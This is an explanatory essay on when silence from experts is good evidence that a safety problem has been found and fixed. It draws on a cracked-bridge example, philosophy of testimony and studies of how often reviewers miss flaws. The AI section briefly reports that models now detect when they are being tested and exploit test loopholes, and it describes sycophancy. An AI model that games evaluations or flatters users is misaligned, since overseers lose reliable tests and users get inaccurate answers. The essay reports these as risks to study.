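# When is it reasonable to assume experts have already found and fixed a safety problem?

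## What is the argument from expert attention?

The argument from expert attention is the inference that, because competent people work on something, they have already found and fixed any serious safety problem with it. People apply it to aircraft, medicines and the wiring in their walls, mostly without noticing. An airline passenger who hears an odd noise from the wing assumes that someone qualified knows about it and has judged it harmless. The passenger is usually right, but it is less obvious what has to be true for the assumption to hold.

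The argument comes up often in debates about artificial intelligence. In a 2020 conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed whether a powerful AI system might pursue a badly chosen goal with disastrous results. Pinker thought that giving an untested system that much power was so plainly foolish that "I don't worry that engineers have to be warned against it". He repeated Russell's own remark that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, they just call it building bridges. Pinker's essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019) gives the evidence for this confidence. Death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of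 the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed the designs.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the argument to future AI (Fortune, 2023). He expected machines to outsmart people eventually and trusted experts to keep them safe: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." He compared AI to the turbojet. Nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make one safe, because it hadn't been invented, but engineers later made it extremely reliable. LeCun's argument depends largely on experts realizing when a system is unsafe. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has defended a more guarded optimism about his colleagues.

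In a joke about the same pattern of thought, two economists are walking down a street when one points out a $20 bill on the ground. The other replies that it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already. *Inadequate Equilibria* (Yudkowsky, 2017) retells the joke and extends the pattern beyond money, using the name "Chesterton's Absence of a Fence" for the argument that if a fence here were a good idea, somebody would have built one. Yudkowsky thinks this reasoning is sometimes sound. A bill that has lain for hours on the floor of a busy railway station is probably fake, but one on a deserted street is worth checking.

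### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Competent people work on this technology and want it to be safe.
2. If it had a serious safety problem, they would have found the problem by now.
3. If they had found such a problem, they would have fixed it by now.
4. Therefore, no serious safety problem remains.

The conclusion follows from the second and third premises alone. The first supports the other two, and in conversation people often state only the first. It is also the easiest to verify, since anyone can look up whether a company employs a safety team. It is much harder to establish whether that team would have caught a particular flaw, and whether the company would then have acted is a separate question. For example, a city may know where all its lead pipes are and have replaced none of them.

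Whether experts have fixed a problem "by now" also depends on when the question is asked. In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell recalled LeCun writing on Facebook that only a very stupid developer would give a powerful system an incorrect objective and release it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, which means choosing what to show people by how likely they are to click on it. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped using it years ago because it was the incorrect objective. On Russell's telling, experts found and fixed the problem after the system had reached a global audience. Until Facebook dropped click-through, the argument's conclusion that experts had already fixed the problem was false.

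### Five steps and a cracked bridge

Finding a safety problem, in any sense useful to the public, takes three steps. Someone has to look for it, detect it, and report it and be believed. Fixing it takes two more, because someone has to make a repair and the repair has to last.

Suppose a steel road bridge has a small crack in a weld underneath the deck. A driver who crosses the bridge every morning notices a rust stain and reasons, perhaps wrongly, that engineers look after bridges and would have closed this one if it were dangerous.

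1. Nobody looks. The county believes that the state inspects the bridge, and the state believes that the county does. Or an inspector comes every two years and examines the road surface and the railings, because those are the items on the form.
2. The inspector looks at the right weld and misses the crack. It is thinner than a hair and lies under paint. An ultrasonic scan would show it, but the inspector has a torch.
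3. The inspector finds the crack and writes it up, and the report goes nowhere. Her last two warnings turned out to be scratches, so her supervisor files this one with them.
4. The supervisor believes her, but a repair means closing the bridge for two months. The county puts up a weight limit, which lorry drivers ignore, and moves the work to next year's budget, and then to the budget after that.
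5. Welders mend the crack properly, for the traffic of that year. Ten years later the lorries are heavier and the weld opens again.

In all five stories, the driver sees an open bridge with traffic on it and no sign of alarm. Any one of the failures is enough to leave the bridge cracked.

Five fairly reliable steps can also add up to an unreliable process. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that a crack gets a lasting repair is then 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so roughly four cracks in ten would remain. To reach 95 percent overall, each step would have to succeed about 99 times in a hundred. This calculation leaves out later inspections, which may catch a crack that one inspector missed, unless whatever hid it the first time is still hiding it. When a step fails, the driver loses her reason for thinking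 that the bridge has no crack, though the bridge may still be safe because there may never have been one.

A step such as detection can fail even when people put great effort into it. Russell's example was Intel's Pentium chip. Intel tested the chip's arithmetic on billions of cases and still missed a fault that made some results wrong. More testing of the same kind might not have exposed the fault, but Russell thought that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a circuit meets its specification, would have.

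### Why everyone relies on it

Even if the driver learned to inspect welds, she could not also learn to check her brakes, her heart medication and the reactor that supplies her electricity. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) uses this fact to defend deferring to experts. He argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something by having good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if the layperson could never follow the expert's evidence. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred.

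Experts are in the same position outside their specialty, and often inside it. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, then measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that counted. Hardwig reported that many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. So a structural engineer who drives across the cracked bridge also relies on the argument from expert attention, unless she has looked at that weld. Similarly, a researcher whose job is to make AI models faster trusts that a colleague has tested whether they are safe.

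But Hardwig's defence requires that the chain of trust end with a person who has the evidence, and that the layperson have some reason to think this person really carried out the inquiry. In ordinary deference, the expert has made a claim, as when a doctor names an illness. In the argument from expert attention, usually no expert has said anything. The driver inferred that the weld was sound because she had heard no warning, much as newspaper readers do when they take what Goldberg, in *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage* (2022), calls the "no news shortcut". If every engineer also takes the lack of a warning to mean that the others have checked the weld, the chain doesn't end with anyone who has checked it.

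In the Future of Life Institute conversation, Russell also told Pinker that the safety culture Pinker admires consists of people pointing out that a certain design will fail in a certain way. Engineers remove failure modes because somebody brings them up, so an engineer who treats the argument from expert attention as a reason to keep quiet makes it less reliable. Pinker agreed that designers should try to anticipate failures, and said he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers. But he still found the scenarios under discussion too far-fetched to count as ordinary safety engineering. Their remaining disagreement was narrower, about which dangers are plausible enough to be worth searching for.

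### What the two errors cost

If the driver accepts the argument when a step has failed, she gets false reassurance and the crack keeps growing. If she rejects it when all five steps have succeeded, she wastes the county's money on a sound bridge and may frighten other people away from using it. Pinker takes the second error very seriously. His examples were nuclear power and genetically modified crops, useful technologies that he thinks exaggerated fear has held back. He also complained that clever people were spending society's "worry budget" on remote dangers from AI when they were needed to work on climate change. Russell also brought up nuclear power, but as an example of the first error. The industry had insisted that it was expert and that nothing could go wrong. After Chernobyl, much of the public rejected the technology along with its benefits. Both accounts can be true, because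 false reassurance before an accident can easily cause excessive alarm after it.

Governments risk the same two errors with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm.

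Checking is often cheaper than either believing the experts or overruling them. Suppose an ultrasonic scan of the bridge costs $2,000 and a collapse would cost $50 million. The scan is worth its price if there is more than one chance in 25,000 that it prevents a collapse. Pinker distrusts this reasoning. He said that a large enough imagined loss would justify any expense against any logically possible danger, including the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. This is a fair complaint about made-up probabilities, but it has less force when people are already building the thing in question. Russell replied that if the world were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding the gerbils, it would be reasonable to ask whether that was a good idea.

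### Three things that "nobody is worried" can mean

A problem is solved when a fix is in use and has survived, under present conditions, tests designed to make it fail. It is examined but open when competent people have studied it, and perhaps reduced it, but have not found a fix that meets that standard. It is unexamined when nobody has competently searched or tested for it, whatever people assume. People may be completely unworried in any of these three cases.

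On the bridge, the solved problem is a repaired weld that has passed a load test with today's lorries. The open problem is a crack that engineers measure every month while they argue about how to repair it. They are used to it, and the public has never heard of it. In the unexamined case, no one has looked under the deck. If someone has searched competently and found nothing, there may be no problem, though how reassuring that is depends on how good the search was. The driver can ignore the repaired weld until the traffic changes, but she would want to know how fast the crack is growing. In the unexamined case, someone needs to inspect the underside of the bridge.

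A question can go unexamined even in a field with many experts. Yudkowsky's wife had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. A lightbox had not helped her, but winter sunshine in Chile had, so he wondered whether far more light at home would work. Many doctors treat this condition, so by the argument from expert attention somebody should have tried this long ago, but he could find no published test. He spent about $600 and put up 130 LED bulbs. According to *Inadequate Equilibria*, her symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she had fewer lights above her for most of the time. One patient without a comparison group is weak evidence about the treatment, and he may have missed an existing study. Still, the number of doctors in the field was a poor guide to whether any of them had asked his question.

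### The minimum about AI

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable AI models. California law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, as copied in AGORA, a database of AI legislation).

Such a model is mostly a huge collection of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). In initial training, the developer's computers have the model repeatedly predict the next piece of an enormous body of text, and adjust the weights slightly to improve each prediction. In post-training, developers refine the model for particular tasks and reward the kinds of answer they want. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability increasingly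 come from this later stage. Because the weights are set by training rather than by hand, developers cannot work out a model's behaviour from them the way a bridge engineer can calculate from drawings what load a girder will bear. They depend heavily on testing to find out what the model does, which matters a great deal for safety.

They do much of that testing before release. For instance, they measure whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and they try to provoke it into harmful behaviour. Then they add safeguards and keep watching after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, calls this layering "defence-in-depth", which is meant to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails. Twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage such risks. The California law, in effect since January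 2026 according to the National Law Review, requires frontier developers with revenues above $500 million to produce such a document, publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part.

Testing has become harder. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Bridge inspectors don't have this problem, because a bridge doesn't behave differently when it is being inspected. Hallucination, in which a model confidently states falsehoods, is a more familiar problem that has been studied but not solved. It has become less common but has not gone away, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for the 2026 review.

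*AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, defines alignment roughly as the effort to make the goals or values of AI systems match those of people. Pinker traces the concern to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who compared a learning machine to a genie that has no obligation to decide as its owner would have decided. A modest present-day example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Developers can train this into a model by accident if the people who rate its answers prefer the flattering ones. Pinker and Russell were arguing about a far more capable system with a badly specified goal. Yudkowsky, who worked on alignment himself, recalls in *Inadequate Equilibria* that before 2015 plenty of effort went into making AI more capable and almost none into alignment. An outsider who assumed that the field's many experts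 must have dealt with the problem would have been trusting them on a question that hardly any of them worked on.

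## When is silence from experts evidence that no problem remains?

The driver on the cracked bridge has heard nothing about the weld, and she reasons that if it were dangerous she would have heard by now. Logic textbooks call this kind of reasoning the argument from ignorance and list it as a fallacy, because a claim may be false even though nobody has shown it to be false. But someone who opens the fridge and sees no milk can safely conclude that there is none. Kallestrup argues in *Knowing from not knowing* (2016) that such an inference is sound when the person would have known if the claim had been false.

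A person can check her own fridge, but she depends on other people to inspect a bridge weld and tell her what they find. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg worked out when silence is informative in such cases. He uses the term "coverage" for a community's reliable habit of discovering and passing on facts of a given kind. *Spreading the Credit* (Palermos, 2015), a paper on how far knowledge depends on other people, gives the example of a football fan who knows that Lionel Messi has not signed for Real Madrid, although nobody has told him so. The fan infers it from two premises: he doesn't remember hearing of such a deal, and he would have heard of it if it had happened. Nearly all the risk of error is in the second premise, because someone who would hear about a football transfer may not hear about a faulty bridge weld.

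### Goldberg's five conditions

Goldberg's book *Relying on Others* (2010) gives five conditions that are together enough for a true belief based on others' silence to count as knowledge. The first is that there is a source, a group of people who tend to report facts of the relevant kind. Sports reporters fill this role for football, but a local prison may have nobody covering it. Goldberg notes that many people still expect the local coverage they had before many local news outlets closed.

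The source must also be reliable at uncovering such facts and publishing them. If the Eiffel Tower had collapsed, reporters would have noticed and said so. They report slow improvements less reliably. Goldberg once told a friend that extreme poverty worldwide had fallen a great deal over two decades. The friend, who followed the news closely, denied it, saying he would have heard. Many journalists knew about the decline but had given it little coverage.

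Enough time must also have passed for the problem to be noticed and reported. In Palermos's example, a person who has had the radio on for 20 minutes, hearing no report of a protest in the city centre, concludes that there isn't one. The listener can reasonably rule out a protest that began an hour ago, but not one that has just begun. Some dangers take far longer to appear. If a drug causes cancer after fifteen years, doctors will have nothing to report before then, however carefully they watch their patients.

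The fourth condition is that no report has reached the listener. This is easy to check in Palermos's example, where an employee who talked to Jim, the office gossip, yesterday and heard nothing about dismissals can assume that nobody lost their job. But people sometimes overlook reports that have reached them. If the county has put up a weight-limit sign at the end of the bridge, the driver has received a report about the bridge every morning, even if they never noticed the sign.

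Finally, silence is evidence only if a report would have reached the listener. A father who doesn't use Twitter can still know that Madonna was alive this morning, because his daughter follows her avidly there and was cheerful at breakfast. The driver has no such link to the county's engineering department, so a warning that stays in an inspection file won't reach her.

Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, merge the conditions about source, reliability and time into one that covers senses and instruments as well as people. The source has to track whether something is the case and make the evidence available. The change is useful for safety, where the source is often a sensor or a test. A quiet smoke alarm is good evidence that the kitchen is not on fire, provided the alarm has a working battery. They also agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert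 that the evidence has to spread beyond whoever first picked it up. The bridge inspector's case failed only this last requirement, because her supervisor filed her report away.

None of these conditions concerns whether known problems have been fixed. If everyone in a trade has known about a danger for thirty years, it is no longer news, and someone who began paying attention last year may hear nothing about it. The danger may persist because the system lacks what Yudkowsky calls adequacy, meaning that it doesn't reliably take opportunities to do good that require little money or effort. So silence is better evidence that nobody has recently found a problem than that nothing needs fixing.

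Goldberg wanted to show that society supplies part of the justification for these beliefs. Palermos objects that, on Goldberg's own account, the individual must judge how much her community would report, so the credit seems to belong to her alone. Whoever deserves the credit, in practice the town needs a newspaper that sends someone to council meetings, and the reader has to know whether it still does.

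### Must experts answer their critics?

So far the driver has heard from nobody. Now suppose a retired welder writes to the local paper every month to say the weld is failing, and the county's engineers never reply. It isn't obvious whether their silence should reassure the driver.

Philosophers discussed a general version of this question in 2025 and 2026. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy 2026) describes a view that Hrishikesh Joshi defended in *Analysis* in 2025, building on work by Ava Thomas Wright, who drew on John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Wright argues that scientists can establish a claim from the evidence, but laypeople can't follow that evidence and have to trust the scientists. Their trust is warranted only if they have some assurance that the scientists can answer every objection that might undermine the claim. Since laypeople can't tell serious objections from worthless ones,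 Wright concludes that nobody may censor either kind.

Joshi goes further and thinks experts must answer objections in public, even bad ones. He thinks this also matters for experts' trust in each other's work, because each is a specialist in some "sub-sub-field" and a layperson everywhere else. On his view, while the welder's letters go unanswered, neither the townspeople nor most of the county's engineers are justified in trusting the bridge.

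Levy replies, too quickly, that if Joshi's reasons were right, nothing the county said would restore the town's trust. Levy's reason is that a person who can't judge the welder's objection can't judge the county's answer either, and that answer might be meant to hide a problem.

Public answers to safety questions help laypeople mainly because other specialists can challenge them. A layperson who can't check a county's calculations can still notice that the county was asked about one weld and answered about another, or that two engineers from elsewhere wrote in to say the answer was wrong.

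Levy's own proposal adapts Goldberg's idea. The driver may ignore the welder's letters if she can justifiably believe that a good objection would already have received a proper answer. For that she needs to be justified in believing three things:

1. If the objection were worth addressing, the engineers would have addressed it.
2. If it were good enough to change their minds, it would have changed them.
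3. If it had changed their minds, she would have heard by now.

Levy says that if she justifiably believes all three, even strong evidence that nobody answered the welder does not undermine her trust. He thinks coverage might hold despite some censorship, as long as the objections still reach the experts.

This is a sensible account of why geologists needn't reply to every flat-earther, but it helps less with the bridge. Levy argues that anyone who is justified in thinking the experts reliable is thereby justified in believing that the first two conditions hold. But the driver wants to know whether the engineers are reliable about this weld. They may be excellent at calculating loads and still have no routine for reading letters from retired welders. Levy's proposal also starts from an objection that somebody has raised, whereas the argument from expert attention has to cover problems that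 nobody has thought of. Finding those takes a search, which is harder than replying to letters.

### Mistaken confidence in coverage

Levy concedes that people can wrongly think they have coverage. Someone who dismisses a bad objection to good science may have exactly the same thoughts as someone who dismisses a good objection to bad science. Levy understands why this leaves people unsatisfied, but says they must learn to live with it.

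*Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (Gerken, 2012) discusses an example from the philosopher Frederick Schmitt that helps to show how much we give up by making the concession. A doctor tests a patient thoroughly for strep throat and tells her that she certainly has it. In a second version, the doctor appears thorough but is guessing. The patient sees and hears the same things both times. Schmitt thinks her belief is equally justified in the two versions, and Goldberg disagrees. Gerken argues that Schmitt's side has a better defence than Goldberg allows, because if doctors in general are reliable, believing doctors is a reliable habit, whichever doctor she happens to meet.

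For a patient deciding whether to take the antibiotics, how often doctors guess matters more than whether she is justified in trusting hers. If one in a hundred doctors guesses, she risks little by trusting her own. If half of them do, she should want a second test, even though her doctor may be careful. She can't learn the proportion by watching one doctor closely. Researchers can estimate it by auditing many doctors, and they have measured how often experts miss things in several fields.

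Levy also concedes that a lack of news coverage doesn't count against claims about esoteric matters. Suppose a video claims that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 2.45 to 3.98 degrees Celsius rather than 2.5 to 4. Levy says he couldn't dismiss it by pointing to the lack of news, because no newspaper would report so small a revision. The same goes for a video that dates the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini to 2500 BCE instead of about 1600 BCE. He thinks this limit does little harm, since coverage still protects the broad beliefs that guide public policy and personal decisions, "when and where it really matters".

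Levy's position is too reassuring for safety problems, because before an accident most of them are details, such as a weld, a dose or a line of code. A crack in a bridge is unlikely to make the news until the bridge falls. His position still partly holds, because drivers don't need to hear about the crack as long as someone who can close the bridge does. An engineer who reads the engineering journals and inspection records may therefore treat their silence as substantial evidence that no problem remains, but silence in the newspaper is almost no evidence.

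Closed circles of information make it harder to correct a mistaken inference from silence. Goldberg cites early evidence from the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla that people's beliefs harden when their preferred news source is selective. A devoted Fox News viewer may reject accurate reports about climate change because he hasn't seen them on Fox, and he can reject the claim that Fox omits such stories for the same reason. Engineers who read the same journals and go to the same conferences can end up in the same position, even when politics isn't involved.

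Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats coverage as a special case of the logician Douglas Walton's theory of when people may close an argument. It is an extreme case because it lets someone dismiss a surprising claim with very little discussion. This saves a lot of time when the claim is silly, but it also means that someone with a correct claim never gets to present her evidence.

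The viewer can list events he knows about from other sources and count how many of them Fox reported. This gives him a rough estimate of how likely Fox is to report that kind of event. The more likely it is, the more strongly Fox's silence suggests that no such event happened.

### What silence is worth

Imagine 1,000 bridges, 200 of which have a dangerous crack. Suppose that inspectors have found and reported 90 percent of the cracks, that they never report a crack that isn't there, and that every report reaches the public. Then 180 of the cracked bridges have been reported and 20 have not. The 800 sound bridges have no reports either, so 20 of the 820 bridges without a report, or 2.4 percent, have a crack.

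In general, let p be the prior, the probability of a problem before anyone takes the silence into account. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that a problem, if it exists, would have been found and reported by now. A problem exists and goes unreported with probability p(1 − d). No problem exists with probability 1 − p, and in that case there is always silence. The probability of a problem given silence is the first of these divided by their sum:

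p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p at 0.2, as on the imaginary bridges, the results are:

| Detection probability | Cracked bridges with no report | All bridges with no report | Chance of a crack, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 820 | about 2% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 900 | about 11% |
| 0.1 | 180 | 980 | about 18% |

On these assumptions, silence lowers the probability of a problem whenever d is above zero, so the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is wrong as a general rule. Pedersen and Kallestrup go further and argue that, with good coverage, a lack of evidence for something can be enough to justify believing it is false. They doubt that Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, was entitled to use the slogan when critics of the Iraq war pointed to the lack of evidence of weapons of mass destruction. Coverage is poor in the bottom row of the table,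 and there the public learns almost nothing from the silence, which lowers the probability of a problem only from 20 percent to 18 percent.

The detection probability, d, is the chance that the first three of the five steps, from looking to being believed, all succeed. If each has a 90 percent chance of succeeding, d is about 0.73 and the chance of a crack given silence is about 6 percent. If the chance that anyone looked is only 50 percent and the other two stay the same, d drops to about 0.41 and the chance of a crack rises to 13 percent. d can't be higher than the chance that the county sent an inspector, however skilled its inspectors are.

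The prior matters as much. With d at 0.9, silence leaves a 9 percent chance of a problem if the prior was 50 percent, and a 0.1 percent chance if it was 1 percent. People can easily count silence twice, first by assuming a problem was unlikely because nobody had mentioned one, and then by lowering that estimate for the same reason. The prior should come from other evidence, such as how often similar bridges have turned out to have cracks.

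Silence is evidence of safety only if a report is more likely when there is a problem than when there isn't. False reports do happen. Pedersen and Kallestrup mention that *Der Spiegel* put an obituary of the elder George Bush online in December 2012, while he was still alive. If inspectors wrongly report a crack on one in ten sound bridges, the chance of a crack given silence rises only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent. But if they also report only one in ten real cracks, that chance is the original 20 percent.

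Checking may still be worth the money even when experts' silence is evidence that no problem remains. If the chance of a crack is 2.4 percent, the $2,000 scan is worth buying as long as at least one in about 600 such cracks would lead to a $50 million collapse that the scan would prevent.

### Ten reviewers and one blind spot

Adding reviewers can raise the detection probability. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of catching a given problem. If ten work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.7^10, or about 2.8 percent. With the same prior of 20 percent, their silence lowers the probability of a problem to about 0.7 percent, which is less than for the inspectors in the top row of the table.

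That result depends heavily on the reviewers being independent. Reviewers have a shared blind spot when the same cause makes many of them miss a problem. For example, every inspector might use a torch to look for a crack that shows up only on an ultrasonic scan. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all ten reviewers are blind to the problem, and that otherwise they work independently, as before. The chance that they all miss it is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7^10, or about 22 percent. If none of them reports a problem, the probability that one exists is about 5 percent, more than seven times as high as with independent reviewers.

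Only a small part of this increase comes from making each reviewer worse on average. Even if the reviewers are good enough when not blind to keep their average at 30 percent, they all miss the problem about 21 percent of the time. Hiring more reviewers hardly helps. With a hundred, the chance that they all miss the problem is still 20 percent, and the probability of a problem given silence is 4.8 percent.

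Blind spots can come from people's incentives as well as their equipment. Joshi argues in *What is the Point of Free Speech?* that when people are penalised for sharing evidence against a view, some of them will keep quiet, so the evidence that reaches everyone else is lopsided. He compares this to an election poll in which 70 percent of respondents favour the Republican, but which sampled only one rural county in Kentucky. Once people learn how the pollster chose the sample, they should give the result little weight.

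Penalties for dissent do the most harm when every employer imposes them. In Joshi's example, a researcher at a university that punishes dissent can move to another, unless all the universities hold the same view. Protecting current employees doesn't fully solve this, because an institution may never hire dissenters in the first place. Joshi is writing about ideology in universities and newspapers, but an engineer who expects every firm in her industry to shun whistleblowers has a similar reason to stay silent. In that case, ten reviewers might all see the crack and none would tell the public.

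Joshi takes from the philosopher Helen Longino the idea that critics can correct one another's assumptions only if they don't all have the same blind spots, though each may have some. The calculation supports this. If the original ten reviewers are joined by one outsider who also catches only 30 percent of problems but doesn't share their blind spot, the probability of a problem given silence falls from 5.3 to 3.7 percent. Adding ninety more reviewers of the original kind instead lowers it only to 4.8 percent.

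The 20 percent is invented, and in a real field nobody may know the figure, but the reasoning can still help decide where to look next. If all ten reviews in this example have missed a crack, there is about a 90 percent chance that the blind spot is the reason, so the county would do better to buy an ultrasonic scanner than to send an eleventh inspector with a torch.

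## How often do experts miss a flaw in something they have examined?

Real reviewers at a leading medical journal catch about 30 percent of problems, the same rate assumed for each of the ten imaginary reviewers.

It's usually hard to know what share of flaws experts miss, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws. Experimenters get round this by adding flaws to a sound piece of work, keeping a record of them, and sending the work to people whose job is to find flaws of that kind.

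### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Godlee and colleagues (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, was about to publish, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who sent back reports commented on an average of two weaknesses. None found more than five, and 16 percent found none, according to *Peer review*, an editorial by Smith (1997), then the journal's editor.

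The experimenters mainly wanted to know whether reviewers do better when they can't see the authors' names, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference. One group didn't know they were in a study, and their results were not significantly different either, so it's hard to blame the low scores on the artificial setting.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger version with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. They planned to send each reviewer three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on failures of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers reviewed each paper. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent.

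After the first paper, some of the reviewers had training, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it had only a small effect. Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies, later reviewed ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

Some errors were much easier to find than others. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60 percent of those who recommended rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the other reviewers. Reviewers were worse at noticing errors about the context of a study. The average therefore overstates how much a panel of reviewers will catch. If each reviewer has a 5 percent chance of noticing a particular error, ten of them working independently will all miss it about 60 percent of the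 time.

The counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who finds one fatal error might reasonably reject the paper without listing the other eight. But reviewers who didn't reject the papers had no such reason to stop, and they reported fewer errors than those who rejected them.

It is debatable how much of this applies to safety review. A journal reviewer usually works unpaid, for a few hours, from a written account of someone else's experiment. An engineer certifying an aircraft part has drawings and test data, and can refuse to sign until the manufacturer runs another test, so she probably catches more than 30 percent of major errors. On the other hand, experimenters can plant only the errors they think of, and the errors that authors make without noticing may be harder to find.

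The studies are better evidence of how little a profession can know about its own reviewers. Scientists had relied on peer review for generations, yet Smith wrote that ten years earlier there had been almost no evidence of how well it worked. He also pointed out that nobody had compared it with publishing papers unreviewed. An editor asked in 1985 whether reviewers catch most major errors would have given an expert's opinion based on hardly any measurement.

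### Radiologists and things they were not looking for

Radiologists are like safety inspectors in that they search for dangerous abnormalities for a living. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, which are small growths that may be cancer. Each radiologist examined five CT scans of 100 to 500 images each. The experimenters had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 radiologists didn't report it.

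Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at the gorilla, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, a review of mistakes in the profession. They had carried out the first of the five steps, looking, but failed at the second. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while attending to something else.

Missing the gorilla may not matter, since it isn't a medical finding. The radiologists were much better at finding nodules than a comparison group without medical training, none of whom saw the gorilla either. Ignoring whatever doesn't look like a nodule may help radiologists find nodules.

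But radiologists also miss things that would matter to the patient. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The final scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of the 50 failed to report the mass, and 15 missed the swollen nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, and the radiologists were searching inside it. Neither years of experience nor the number of scans a radiologist read each week predicted who would notice.

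The most useful comparison in that review used MRI scans of 60 patients known to have a certain kind of lesion. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 of the patients. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. So a directed search found most of what routine readings had missed, without needing a better scanner.

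The driver who learns that "an engineer has inspected the bridge" should therefore ask what the engineer was inspecting it for.

The evidence is mixed on whether greater expertise makes people less likely to miss things they aren't looking for. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues describe, about 58 percent of police trainees failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, a 2023 study of fingerprint analysts, found that the analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. Police officers learn to worry about guns, whereas the gorilla was irrelevant to the analysts' work. Hults and colleagues suggest that training may help by teaching people to expect more kinds of finding, without making them better at noticing the truly unexpected. They recommend adding reviewers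 who have different expectations or are searching for something else.

Better equipment can also narrow attention. In one small study from the review, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model cadaver that contained a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. Those whose display outlined the anatomy steered more accurately, but only 1 of 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of 17 who used an ordinary display. An inspection tool designed around a past accident could similarly lead inspectors to miss other problems.

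Hults and colleagues criticize much of this research. Many of the samples are tiny, and several experiments hid two objects at once, so noticing the first may have made people more alert to the second. The gorilla study doesn't specify exactly what counted as noticing. These faults make the exact percentages unreliable and the psychological explanation less clear. They matter less to a patient, who is no better off if the radiologist missed the mass for a reason other than inattentional blindness.

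### How long software flaws survive

Each expert in an experiment gets one short look, but real systems may stay in use for decades, which gives later reviewers many chances to catch what earlier ones missed. Software is a good place to measure how well this works, because programmers keep a dated record of every change to their code. When someone finds a flaw, anyone can look up roughly when it was introduced.

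Open-source software, whose code anyone may read, has its own version of the argument that experts will already have found the flaws. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay from the late 1990s on how volunteers built the Linux operating system, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people look at the code, every bug will be obvious to somebody.

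This is plausible for bugs that get in people's way. If a program crashes whenever someone prints a long document, a user who prints long documents will soon complain. A vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker could use, often causes no trouble until the attack. A million people may use the program every day without any of them having a reason to read the faulty lines. Raymond's claim is about what happens when enough people look, and the fact that anyone may read the code isn't evidence that enough people have.

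In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined how long such flaws stay hidden. A private group of researchers let them analyse more than 200 vulnerabilities that the group had found or bought and had built attacks for. On average, a vulnerability and its attack remained usable for 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and a quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the stockpile.

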